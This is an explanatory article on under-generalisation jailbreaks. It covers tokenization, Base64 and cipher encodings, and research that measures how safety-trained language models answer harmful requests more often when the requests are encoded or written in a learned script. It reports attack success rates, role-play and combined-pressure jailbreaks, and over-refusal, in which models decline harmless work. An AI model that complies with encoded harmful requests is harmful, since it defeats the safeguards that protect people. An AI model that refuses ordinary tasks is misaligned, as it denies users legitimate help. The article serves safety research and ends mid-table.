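# Under-generalisation attacks on large language models and unusual input encodings

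## How language models read text and learn to refuse

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their developers train the models to decline requests for help with serious harm. This training sometimes fails on text that the model can still read. A model may understand a request written in Base64, in a simple cipher or in a language with few speakers, yet fail to decline it even though it would decline the same request in plain English. An under-generalisation attack exploits this failure by putting a harmful request into such a form. Researchers more often call the underlying problem mismatched generalisation.

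### One sentence in three forms

An encoding is a rule that rewrites text in another form, from which anyone who knows the rule can recover the original. The original, in ordinary language, is the plaintext. One proverb looks like this in plaintext and in two common encodings:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Plaintext | Many hands make light work. |
| Base64 | TWFueSBoYW5kcyBtYWtlIGxpZ2h0IHdvcmsu |
| Letter shift of 13 places | Znal unaqf znxr yvtug jbex. |

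The letter shift replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, and leaves spaces and punctuation unchanged. For example, "Many" becomes "Znal". Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying the shift again restores the proverb. This shift is called ROT13 and is a type of Caesar cipher, which moves every letter by the same number of places.

Base64 works on the bits that represent text. A computer stores the characters M, a and n as the numbers 77, 97 and 110, which in binary are 01001101, 01100001 and 01101110. Base64 splits those 24 bits into four groups of six (010011, 010110, 000101, 101110), treats the groups as the numbers 19, 22, 5 and 46, and replaces each number with the matching character from a fixed list of 64 printable characters. The result is TWFu. Every three characters become four, so the proverb's 27 characters become 36.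 A letter has no fixed counterpart, because its encoding depends on where it falls within a group of three. The word "hands" on its own becomes aGFuZHM=, but that string doesn't appear in the encoded proverb, where the word begins at a different point in a group.

Anyone can decode Base64 and ROT13 without a key. Programmers use Base64 to send images and attachments through channels that accept only text, and forum users write film spoilers in ROT13 so that nobody reads them by accident.

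### Tokens

Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens and replaces each with a number that marks its place in a fixed vocabulary. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) explain in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* that each number then points to an embedding, a long list of values meant to capture the token's meaning, and that the model computes with these embeddings. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives the example of "strawberry", which GPT-4's tokenizer cuts into "str", "raw" and "berry". The model receives three numbers, which do not spell out the word's ten letters.

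*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck) describes byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build a tokenizer's vocabulary. The procedure starts with single characters. It then repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the same joins in the order it learned them.

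Suppose a toy tokenizer has learned only three joins: "a" with "n", "an" with "d", and "h" with "and". It splits "hands" into two tokens, "hand" and "s". None of the joins applies to the shifted word "unaqf", so it becomes five single-letter tokens. Real vocabularies are far larger (about 128,000 entries for Meta's Llama 3.2, about 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3), so some short pieces will match by chance, but shifted text still splits into more tokens. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) ran a 613-character passage from the "I have a dream" speech through the tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The passage took 128 tokens in plain English and 294 with every letter shifted three places, so the average fell from about 4.8 characters per token to about 2.1.

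Other rewritings inflate the count much more. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, put the same 501 texts through nine ciphers and counted tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer. Five of their ten averages:

| Form of the text | Average tokens | Relative to plaintext |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | 96 | 1.00 |
| Rail fence (same letters, new order) | 219 | 2.28 |
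| Letter shift of 3 places | 238 | 2.48 |
| Morse code | 661 | 6.90 |
| Bacon cipher (five As and Bs for each letter) | 760 | 7.93 |

In the rail fence row, the token count more than doubles even though the cipher only reorders the letters of the original. This is because strings get their own tokens when they appear often, and scrambled English appears rarely. Roberts and colleagues found the same effect when they randomly replaced characters in an English essay, a few more at each step. The number of characters per token fell exponentially.

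Tokenizers split even ordinary text unevenly, and encoded text is an extreme case. An English word picked at random from a large dictionary takes between two and three tokens on most of the tokenizers that Roberts and colleagues compared, and the number of characters per token differs almost tenfold between emojis and essays or program code. The count also varies by tokenizer. "Antidisestablishmentarianism" is nine tokens for the early Llama models and five for Gemini. Unusual symbols are split poorly even when the tokenizer can represent any string byte by byte. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that one such tokenizer, with 131,072 entries, breaks logical and mathematical signs into rare fragments that the model handles poorly, while the same operators written in keyboard characters take one or two common tokens.

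### Kinds of unusual input

Base64 and letter shifts belong to a wider family of inputs that differ from everyday prose. It helps to sort them by what they change:

- The characters: other symbols stand in for the letters, or the letters change places, as in Base64, Morse code, reversed text or numerals that replace similar-looking letters.
- The split into tokens: the text stays the same to the last character, and only the cuts fall in different places.
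- The language: the request moves into another natural language, perhaps one with little text on the web.
- The genre: language and spelling stay ordinary, but the request arrives as something other than a plain question, for instance as program code.

A tokenizer always splits the same string in the same way, but that split is only one of many its vocabulary allows. Geh and colleagues point out that Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", though its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which form the same word. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the string, and normal training uses only the standard one.

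The four kinds overlap, since new characters nearly always change how the text splits into tokens. A translation is not strictly an encoding, because nobody can recover the exact original wording from it. Terms also vary. Maskey and colleagues use "encoding" only for changes of format such as Morse code, "substitution" for replacing one letter with another, and "transposition" for rearranging letters. Zychlinski and Kainan count letter shifts, reversed text and Base64 as encodings, and this broader usage is more convenient for questions about safety.

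### Pretraining, and where the ability to decode comes from

A model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict each next token from the ones before in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After each error, the training process slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its output. The model gets better at whatever the text contains, without anyone choosing which skills to teach. Web text contains many languages, large amounts of program code, and encoded strings, such as Base64 inside web pages and e-mails, ROT13 on discussion forums, and Morse code in hobbyists' guides.

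The text a model is trained on affects which ciphers it can decode. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) notes that shifts of 13 are most common on online forums, while shifts of one and three mostly appear in texts that explain ciphers. Other shifts are rarer. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13 places. When the same sentence was shifted by eight, the model produced a fluent but unrelated line, although counting back eight letters is no harder than counting back 13.

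Morse code and the Bacon cipher both multiply the number of tokens by seven or eight, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, recovered 96% of Maskey and colleagues' Morse texts exactly and none of their Bacon texts. Maskey and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each code occurs in pretraining text. This is an inference from behaviour, since the companies have not published that text, but it fits the results on letter shifts. It also suggests that a high token count alone does not make an encoding unreadable.

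A model can also learn a task or pattern, including a new format, from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. When Maskey and colleagues gave GPT-4o a prompt with nine worked examples, one for each cipher, the share of texts in the three-place shift that it decoded exactly rose from 66% to 90%. Familiarity from pretraining also seems to matter less for newer models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. With the same nine examples, OpenAI's o4-mini decoded 88% of texts in a reversed alphabet (A for Z, B for Y and so on), while GPT-4o decoded 17%.

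### Fine-tuning and refusals

A model that has only been pretrained continues a harmful request as readily as a recipe. Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant by further adjusting its weights on a smaller, deliberately chosen set of examples. In the simplest version, the examples are requests paired with good answers. In another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same request, and training then makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes the common aim as an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless.

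Safety training teaches a model to refuse. A refusal is a reply that declines a request, whether with a one-line apology, an explanation or an offer of something safer. The examples used in safety training amount to a tiny fraction of the pretraining data and are much less varied. Most are plain requests in ordinary spelling and widely spoken languages. Geh and colleagues observe that none of the current safety techniques they review accounts for non-standard token splits. Safety training does not teach a separate rule for Base64 or for each rare language, so whether the model refuses requests in these forms depends on how far its training on ordinary requests generalises.

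Models can also learn to refuse too broadly. Lin and colleagues mention models that decline to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which is a routine way to stop a program. They call this overkill, but the more common term is over-refusal.

Many services add a guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which is a separate and usually smaller model that screens the main model's input, output, or both. Zychlinski and Kainan argue that because a guard model has its own training data, the main model may be able to interpret an encoded message that the guard cannot. Guard models also complicate testing, because when a commercial service turns down an encoded request, an outsider often cannot tell whether the main model refused or a guard blocked the input or output.

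### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what its developers trained it to decline. Lin and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from adversarial attacks and prompt injection. They use "adversarial attack" to mean any deliberate distortion of a model's input, during training or use, that causes a wrong output, such as a misclassified picture. Prompt injection plants instructions in material that a model processes, to divert it from its assigned task. An under-generalisation attack is a jailbreak that relies on the form of the request and needs no change to the model.

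The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that draw an unsafe answer:

ASR = (I(Q₁) + I(Q₂) + … + I(Qₙ)) / n

Here Q₁ to Qₙ are the test requests, and I is 1 if the model complied with the request and 0 if it did not. If the model gives unsafe answers to 30 of 200 requests, the rate is 15%.

The hard part of calculating the attack success rate is determining I, which records whether an attack succeeded. Some studies search the reply for stock phrases such as "I am sorry" and count every reply without one as a success. Others have a second language model judge the reply. Lin and colleagues note that this is the main difference between studies' definitions of the rate. The choice matters more than usual for encoded requests, because a model may misread the message and reply with nonsense. A phrase search counts that reply as a successful attack because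 it contains no apology, whereas a competent judge would count it as a failure because it doesn't help anyone do harm.

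## What under-generalisation means

A model's safe behaviour under-generalises to an unusual form of input when two conditions hold together:

1. The model can still do ordinary tasks in that form, roughly as well as in plaintext.
2. It behaves markedly less safely in that form than in plaintext.

Both conditions compare the model with itself. If a model gives harmful help in both plain English and Base64, its safety training is poor in general and the encoding does not explain the failure. Safety training also hasn't under-generalised if the model answers letter-shifted text with gibberish, because the model has no ability in that form for the training to cover.

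*Modal Aphasia* (2025) shows the failure in a small experiment. The researchers trained image-generating models to refuse prompts about feet, which stood in for an unsafe subject. The models refused most prompts that contained the word "feet" and never refused prompts about safe subjects. But when the prompt used "secondary balance units", a rare expression for feet, only one of the models ever refused. Refusal rates also varied between training runs. A developer who has never heard of the rare expression has no way to check whether a model refuses prompts that use it.

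The usual name is mismatched generalisation, which *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still uses for attacks through kinds of input that pretraining included but safety training covered poorly. Strictly, that name refers to a cause (two stages of training that cover different inputs), while "under-generalisation" describes the result that a tester can observe.

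Neither condition is specific to encodings, and under-generalisation can happen in other settings. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that refusals learned in text do not always carry over when a model controls a robot, and links this to the same weakness in safety training. The evidence is preliminary because each task had only one wording and the groups were small.

### The 2023 account and its tests

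The standard account comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two reasons why safety training fails.

They call the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict. To refuse, the model must then disobey an innocent-looking instruction or break off a text at an unlikely point, and training has penalised both.

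The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Safety training is much narrower than pretraining, so it leaves some of the model's abilities untouched. Wei and colleagues think following instructions in Base64 is probably one such ability, because the safety data are unlikely to contain such unnatural inputs. They could not check this because the companies keep their models and data private, and they describe their evidence as indirect.

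*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* tests its account with 30 methods, including a control that sends each request unchanged, on three models from the spring of 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 and smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The main set has 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The developers had used such examples to guide safety training, which made it harder to get the models to comply. The paper also checks the three most successful attacks on another 317 requests generated by GPT-4.

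The researchers labelled every reply by hand as a refusal, an unsafe answer on the topic, or unclear. The "unclear" label keeps misreadings separate from refusals and successful attacks. The researchers did not check whether the unsafe answers were accurate.

Each cell below gives the percentages of unsafe, refused and unclear replies to the 32 requests:

| Form | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
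|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | 3 / 94 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 3 / 97 / 0 |
| Base64 request and reply | 34 / 66 / 0 | 38 / 56 / 6 | 3 / 6 / 91 |
| Base64 request only | 9 / 88 / 3 | 0 / 97 / 3 | 0 / 53 / 47 |
| ROT13 request | 16 / 22 / 62 | 3 / 6 / 91 | 6 / 19 / 75 |

When both the prompt and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4's unsafe answers rose from one to 11 and Claude's from none to 12. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the less capable model, stayed at one and so looked safer. This was apparently only because it could not follow the text, as 91% of its replies were unclear.

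Wei and colleagues found that encoding both the request and the reply had a much larger effect than encoding either alone. They also say that encoding the request mattered more than encoding the reply, but their evidence for this is weaker. GPT-4 gave three unsafe answers when only the request was encoded and two when only the reply was, while Claude gave none and one respectively. A difference of one request in 32 is too small to settle which mattered more.

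The check on the first condition was also thin, because one question is too few to establish that a model can work in a given form. For each method, the researchers asked one harmless riddle, whose answer was "unicorn". GPT-4 answered it correctly in every Base64 version. Claude got it wrong in the version that drew 12 unsafe answers, though an unsafe answer that stays on topic is evidence that the model read the request. GPT-4 also solved the riddle in ROT13, yet 20 of its 32 replies to harmful requests in ROT13 were unclear.

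All three models are now several generations old, so their rates are only of historical interest. Later work has kept the two failure modes but made the definition and the measurement more precise.

### A guarantee over every input with the same meaning

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a safe response to one input should guarantee a safe response to every other input with the same meaning. If a model declines a request in English, it should also decline it when it is written in Welsh or in a cipher, or spread over several messages.

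The formal version starts from two sets of inputs and a link, M, that pairs each member of one set with exactly one member of the other. The link is structural if every pair has the same meaning. To count as having the same meaning, two inputs must meet two requirements:

- They convey the same core content. A clearly specified transformation, such as translation, can establish this, and so can a similarity score from a model that represents meanings as lists of numbers.
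- They are equally harmful, so that I(x) = I(y), where I is 1 for an unsafe input and 0 for a safe one.

A system is "M-link safe" if, whenever it responds safely to an input in one set, it also responds safely to the input that M pairs with it in the other set. Broomfield and colleagues would consider the whole problem solved once a system is M-link safe for all reasonable kinds of link. The definition covers translations as well as strict encodings, because M only has to pair up examples.

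Under-generalisation is narrower than mismatched generalisation. One of Wei and colleagues' examples of mismatched generalisation was a request for an article in the style of a particular website that appeared in the model's pretraining data but not in its safety training. Broomfield and colleagues exclude that case because it is a different request, whereas an encoded request is the same request in another form. They also exclude competing-objectives attacks because the added instructions can change a request's meaning a great deal.

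"The Structural Safety Generalization Problem" calls the full guarantee strong structural safety generalisation and offers a weak version as a more tractable research target. The weak version still requires equal meaning, but it considers only attacks that people can explain in simple terms, that work on several models, and that work for many harmful requests without modification.

M-link safety is incomplete as a definition of under-generalisation because it has no condition about ability. A model that can't read Welsh and answers every Welsh request with harmless nonsense passes if it is safe in English. A model that refuses everything also passes. So does a model that complies with every harmful request in both forms, because the guarantee applies only where one of the two responses is safe. Meeting the standard shows that a model is consistent between forms, but not that it is useful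 in either form or even safe.

### Four quantities

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, supply the missing condition by measuring ability and safety side by side. Let f(x) be the model's reply to input x, and let T be a rule that rewrites text in a new form. The tester needs n ordinary tasks, x₁ to xₙ, and m harmful requests, h₁ to hₘ, and computes four averages:

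U_o = [U(f(x₁)) + … + U(f(xₙ))] / n

U_t = [U(Π(f(T(x₁)))) + … + U(Π(f(T(xₙ))))] / n

A_o = [A(f(h₁)) + … + A(f(hₘ))] / m

A_t = [A(Π(f(T(h₁)))) + … + A(Π(f(T(hₘ))))] / m

U scores task utility, for instance 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. A scores alignment failure. In the main experiments, A is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 otherwise, so A_o and A_t are attack success rates. The subscripts o and t stand for "original" and "transformed". Π decodes an encoded reply into plaintext before marking, so the same marking scheme applies to both forms.

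The definition uses two differences, the loss of utility (U_o − U_t) and the rise in alignment failure (A_t − A_o). Safe behaviour under-generalises when the loss of utility is small and the rise in alignment failure is large. Li and colleagues set no cut-off for either, so "markedly" in the second condition is a matter of judgement. They also warn against treating the two differences as amounts on one scale, and rightly, because a ten-point fall in mathematics scores is not equivalent to a ten-point rise in unsafe answers.

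They put three restrictions on T. It must be reversible, so that no information is lost. Its output must not resemble ordinary language or familiar ciphers. It must also be a simple, fixed rule, because if the new form were hard to decode, a change in behaviour might come from the difficulty rather than the form.

A model has never encountered such a rule, so Li and colleagues first teach it the rule by fine-tuning or with examples in the prompt. Before being taught, GPT-4.1 mini scored zero on both U_t and A_t. Fine-tuning alone can weaken refusals, even in plaintext, so they measure A_o again afterwards instead of relying on the model's original score.

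The averages are easier to measure than Broomfield and colleagues' guarantee, but they can miss violations of it. Suppose 5 of 100 harmful requests succeed in plaintext and a different 5 succeed in the new form. A_o and A_t are then both 5%, even though ten requests got a safe response in one form and an unsafe response in the other. A tester has to compare the two forms request by request to find these violations.

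### Four cases

The next table applies the definition to four imaginary models, using invented numbers. Each model gets 20 ordinary tasks and 20 harmful requests, first in plaintext and then in a new form. The entries are counts out of 20. The last column supplements the four quantities.

| Behaviour in the new form | Tasks solved, plaintext (U_o) | Tasks solved, new form (U_t) | Unsafe answers, plaintext (A_o) | Unsafe answers, new form (A_t) | Ordinary tasks refused, new form |
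|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and refuses correctly | 16 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reads and complies | 16 | 15 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Cannot read the text | 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |

Only the model that reads and complies meets both conditions. It loses one task in the new form and gains ten unsafe answers.

On A_t alone, the last two models rank as the safest of the four, ahead of the one that reads the new form and refuses correctly, but U_t shows that neither is useful in the new form. These two models have the same values for all four quantities and differ only in how many harmless tasks they refuse. This difference matters because a model that can't read the form today may learn to read it after an upgrade, and its safety in that form is then an open question, whereas the model that refuses everything is already failing its honest users. *Refusing Everything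 Looks Safe* (2026) builds this check into its test by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same themes and computing a harm gap, the difference between the two refusal rates.

U has to be measured on harmless text, because refusals distort reading tests that use harmful text. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked five models from 2024 to decode texts, a task that harms nobody whatever the texts say. Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly recovered 99% of harmless texts in a Caesar cipher but only 64% of harmful instructions. Its score for partial matches fell by the same amount, from 1.00 to 0.65, as one would expect if the model had refused to decode about a third of the harmful texts and decoded the rest perfectly.

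With the reversed alphabet, by contrast, exact recovery fell from 90% to 58%, but the partial score fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, so most of the failures were probably small errors rather than refusals. A tester who measured ability only on the harmful texts would have underestimated how well Claude read the Caesar cipher, and might have classified a model that reads the text and refuses as one that cannot read it.

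Real results don't always fit one of the four rows. GPT-4's 2023 results on ROT13 fall between the second and third. Twenty of its 32 replies were unclear, but five of the 12 clear ones were unsafe, compared with one of 32 in plaintext. When a model can read a form only some of the time, misreadings lower A_t, so the overall attack success rate can be modest even when the rate among the requests it understood is high.

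The second condition is also hard to meet when a model is already unsafe in plaintext. Mistral-7B, a small open model in Li and colleagues' study, gave unsafe answers to about 80% of harmful plaintext requests after fine-tuning, so its behaviour could hardly get much worse in another form. The same study found an exception to the first condition. When the researchers inserted random noise into the transformed text, one model's scores on ordinary tasks collapsed, but a substantial share of its answers to harmful requests remained unsafe. A model needs every digit to solve a mathematics problem but may get the gist of a request from much less of the text. A low U_t is therefore good evidence that a model can't work in a form, but weaker evidence that it understands nothing.

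### Failures that resemble it

Role-play jailbreaks ask the model to speak as a character who ignores the rules. They usually arrive in ordinary language, so the model's ability to read them is not in question, and what they exploit is the pull between following instructions and being safe. The 2023 results suggest that this really is a separate weakness. Wei and colleagues tested four popular role-play prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website:

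| Model | Unsafe answers, four role-play prompts | Unsafe answers, Base64 request and reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% to 97% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 0% to 75% | 34% |
| Claude v1.3 | 0% to 9% | 38% |

The model most vulnerable to role-play was the least vulnerable to Base64, and vice versa. If both attacks exploited one general weakness in refusal, models more vulnerable to one should also be more vulnerable to the other. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against harmful role-play, which worked on role-play but gave little protection against Base64.

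Li and colleagues make a related distinction between refusal failure, in which a model gives harmful help in ordinary text, and semantic evasion, in which the harmful meaning survives in an altered form. A separate filter may still catch a refusal failure, but it may miss semantic evasion.

An optimised suffix is a string of tokens, often meaningless to a reader, found by searching for text that makes a particular model more likely to give an unsafe answer. The attacker adds this string to the request, which stays in plaintext. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) examined 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* and found that strings optimised on one often failed on another. An encoding is instead a rule for rewriting the whole request. Base64, for example, is not specific to any model, so any model that has learned to read it is a possible target.

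Researchers disagree about how to classify these strings. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) uses only Wei and colleagues' two categories and puts prompts found by search under competing objectives. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, add a third category, lack of robustness. They define mismatched generalisation as concerning regions of the pretraining data that safety training leaves out, and lack of robustness as concerning regions that it covers with too few examples. This distinction makes sense in theory but is hard to apply, because the difference between no examples and too few is one of degree and outsiders can't inspect the data. A tester can check the two behavioural conditions without knowing what went into training. Under those conditions, a suffix attack doesn't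 count as under-generalisation, because the request never changes form.

Over-refusal is close to the opposite error. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute it to harmless wording in the harmful examples used for safety training. The model can learn to associate phrases such as "Can you help me" with refusal because they appear in those examples.

The same model can make both errors. Claude v1.3 gave 12 unsafe answers in Base64, and it also failed to answer the harmless riddle inside two of the four role-play prompts. A model can even make both errors in the same form, by refusing some harmless encoded requests and answering some dangerous ones. A single refusal rate for that form would not show either error, because it would average them together.

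### Attacks that mix failure modes

Many attacks combine an encoding with pressure to comply. Wei and colleagues built three such combinations around Base64. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to between 56% and 94% of the 32 requests, depending on the combination, and Claude v1.3 to between 66% and 84%, well above the rates for Base64 alone. The small number of requests does not explain these high rates, because the two strongest combinations did about as well or better on the larger set of 317 requests, at 86% and 93% for GPT-4 and 89% and 87% for Claude.

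When requests were in plain text, two kinds of pressure each led GPT-3.5 Turbo to give unsafe answers to 28% of them. When both kinds were combined with Base64, the model gave no unsafe answers, and every reply was unclear. An attack that mixes pressure with encoding still depends on the first condition, because pressure to comply can't work if the model can't read the request.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify the mixtures. Peláez-González and colleagues give them their own category, while *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) counts the combination itself as mismatched generalisation. It hypothesises that a model may withstand several techniques separately but fail when they are combined, because safety training never covered the combination. That may well be true, but it makes the term very broad. Safety training has failed to cover almost any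 jailbreak that works, and a category that includes all of them no longer distinguishes Base64 from role-play. The term under-generalisation is more useful when reserved for the part of the effect that comes from the change of form.

Isolating that part takes an extra comparison, even in tests that aren't meant to mix anything. An encoded request usually comes with a few sentences that announce the encoding and ask the model to work with it, and these sentences can themselves affect refusals. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* objects that comparing plaintext with encoded requests attributes the effect of these sentences to the encoding. It proposes adding a third version of each request, with the same sentences around unencoded text. If a model refuses this version less often than plaintext, the surrounding sentences account for that much of the change, and only a further drop once the text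 is encoded counts towards under-generalisation.

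## Experiments that compare competence and safety on the same encoded text

Li and colleagues measured their four quantities in eight models to find out whether a model that had learned an invented script would also refuse harmful requests in that script. Four were small open models with seven or eight billion weights: Llama3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The other four were commercial: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.3 Instant, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet.

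### Teaching a model an invented script

The main script replaced each letter with another according to a fixed rule. The open models and GPT-4.1 mini learned it through fine-tuning, and the other three learned it from a long block of examples in the prompt. Most examples were harmless, such as mathematics problems and everyday instructions, but in the main runs a tenth were harmful requests with answers that complied. Such examples could make a model less safe whatever script they were in, so the runs without them, described below, are important.

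The researchers measured task utility with three standard tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a widely used collection. The researchers held back 100 items from each of the four sets for testing. Two other language models rated every decoded answer to a harmful request on a scale from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as unsafe only if both gave it at least 3. A person also checked 100 of GPT-4.1 mini's answers in the script, and the automatic labels matched the human ones in 96 cases.

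Before it learned the script, GPT-4.1 mini scored between 79% and 91% on the three ability tests in English but zero on all of them in the script. Its lack of unsafe answers in the script was therefore due to incompetence rather than safety.

### Results after fine-tuning

The next table gives percentages after fine-tuning, first in English and then in the script. They are averages over three runs.

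| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63 → 53 | 89 → 90 | 83 → 88 | 13.3 → 74.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 35 → 37 | 57 → 72 | 63 → 64 | 3.7 → 67.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 37 → 28 | 79 → 65 | 55 → 55 | 18.7 → 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55 → 40 | 75 → 68 | 75 → 5 | 3.7 → 67.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 → 29 | 75 → 69 | 53 → 54 | 80.3 → 78.0 |

GPT-4.1 mini lost about ten points on MMLU and gained slightly on the other two tests, while its unsafe answers rose by 61 points. That rise is in addition to the changes that fine-tuning had already caused in English, where the model's MMLU score fell from 79% to 63% and its unsafe answers rose from zero to 13.3%.

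With 100 items per test, chance alone can move a percentage by up to about ten points either way. Most of the changes in utility are therefore too small to interpret individually, but chance can't explain an increase of 50 or 60 points in unsafe answers. The researchers also extended the harmful set to 300 requests for three of the models, and the increases barely changed. The extra 200 requests were rewordings of the first 100, so this is a weaker check than 200 new requests would have been.

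Two models don't fit the pattern. Mistral-7B was already so unsafe in English that it had little room to get worse. Qwen2.5-7B kept most of its ability on the multiple-choice tests but lost nearly all of its arithmetic ability, which Li and colleagues attribute to unstable learning in that one combination of model and task. Some MMLU scores also had little room to fall, since Gemma-7B's 28% and Mistral-7B's 29% are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. These scores are weak evidence of how much knowledge survived the change of script. They are better evidence of whether the models could read it, because a fine-tuned model got credit for an answer only if it had first written the question out correctly in English.

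### Results from examples in the prompt

Gemini 3 Flash learned the script from its prompt and stayed within 7.3 points of its English scores on all three tests, but its rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 0% to 12.0%. Claude also scored noticeably lower on MMLU in the script, apparently because it often withheld an answer or asked for clarification, so the drop may not mean that it read the script poorly.

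GPT-5.3 Instant behaved differently from both. In the run that the researchers broke down reply by reply, it complied with one of 100 harmful requests, refused 70 in plain English and 26 in the script, and gave three unclear replies. Two newer Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, returned empty replies marked as refusals, and the researchers left them out of the results. They suspect that Anthropic had changed its filters between versions. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet therefore apply only to services that accepted the script when tested in April 2026, and don't represent commercial models in general.

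### Comparing like with like

A quiz question has one right answer, whereas a harmful request usually asks for an essay or a set of instructions. Differences between the two might therefore reflect the kind of task more than its harmfulness. To check, Li and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart to each of the 100 harmful requests, with the same structure, subject area and approximate length. For example, they paired a request for an article on how to traffic endangered species with a request for one on how to protect them. People then judged whether each reply did what the harmless request asked.

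| Model | Harmless counterparts fulfilled, English → script | Unsafe answers, English → script |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.0 → 98.3 | 13.3 → 74.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 91.7 → 87.3 | 3.7 → 67.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 89.3 → 85.0 | 18.7 → 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3 → 83.7 | 3.7 → 67.0 |

This is the most convincing comparison in the study. None of the four models lost more than 4.4 points on the harmless requests. Even Qwen2.5-7B could follow ordinary instructions in the script, though it could hardly do arithmetic in it.

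Another difference between the two sides turned out to matter more. On harmless examples, the fine-tuned models learned to restate the question in English before answering in the script. On harmful ones, they learned to stay in the script throughout. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the same format on both sides, using two models that had trained on harmless examples only. These were the percentages of unsafe answers, again in English and then in the script:

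| Format | Llama3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| As in the main experiment | 1.7 → 40.3 | 17.3 → 49.3 |
| Never restates the request in English | 2.0 → 41.3 | 18.3 → 48.7 |
| Always restates the request in English | 2.3 → 14.3 | 17.7 → 20.7 |

When neither side of the comparison included a restatement, the gap stayed the same, so the mismatch in formats did not cause it. When the models always restated the request, the gap shrank to 12 points for Llama3-8B and three for Gemma-7B. Li and colleagues explain that once the harmful request appears in English, the model's existing refusals apply again. They reasonably regard this version as a poor test of whether refusal carries over to the script, but the result also means that the size of the gap depends heavily on how the model works through the text. The rises of 50 to 60 points in the main results come from models that handle harmful requests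 without translating them first.

### Adaptation on harmless data alone

The middle column of that table shows that the gap also appears without harmful training examples. After learning the script from harmless text only, Llama3-8B gave unsafe answers to 40.3% of harmful requests in the script, compared with 1.7% in English. Before the fine-tuning, it gave no unsafe answers in either form. The gap widened when harmful examples made up a fifth of the training data, with unsafe answers rising to 79.7% in the script but only 5.3% in English.

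In one harmless-only run behind the 40% figure, Llama3-8B complied with 41 of the 100 requests, refused ten and gave unclear replies to the other 49, although the researchers found no decoding failures. Of the 51 clear replies, about four in five complied.

The low rate of unsafe answers in English suggests that fine-tuning did not simply weaken the model's refusals, and a further experiment makes this explanation even less likely. The researchers added examples of refusals to Llama3-8B's training data. English examples hardly changed the rate of unsafe answers in the script, which was 38.3%, but the same examples written in the script reduced it to 8.3% and left scores on ordinary tasks about the same. The small effect of the English examples fits the study's finding that Llama3-8B's internal activations mark harmful requests less distinctly in the script than in English.

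For the models that learned from their prompts, removing the harmful examples changed the picture considerably:

| Model | English | Script, a tenth of examples harmful | Script, all examples harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
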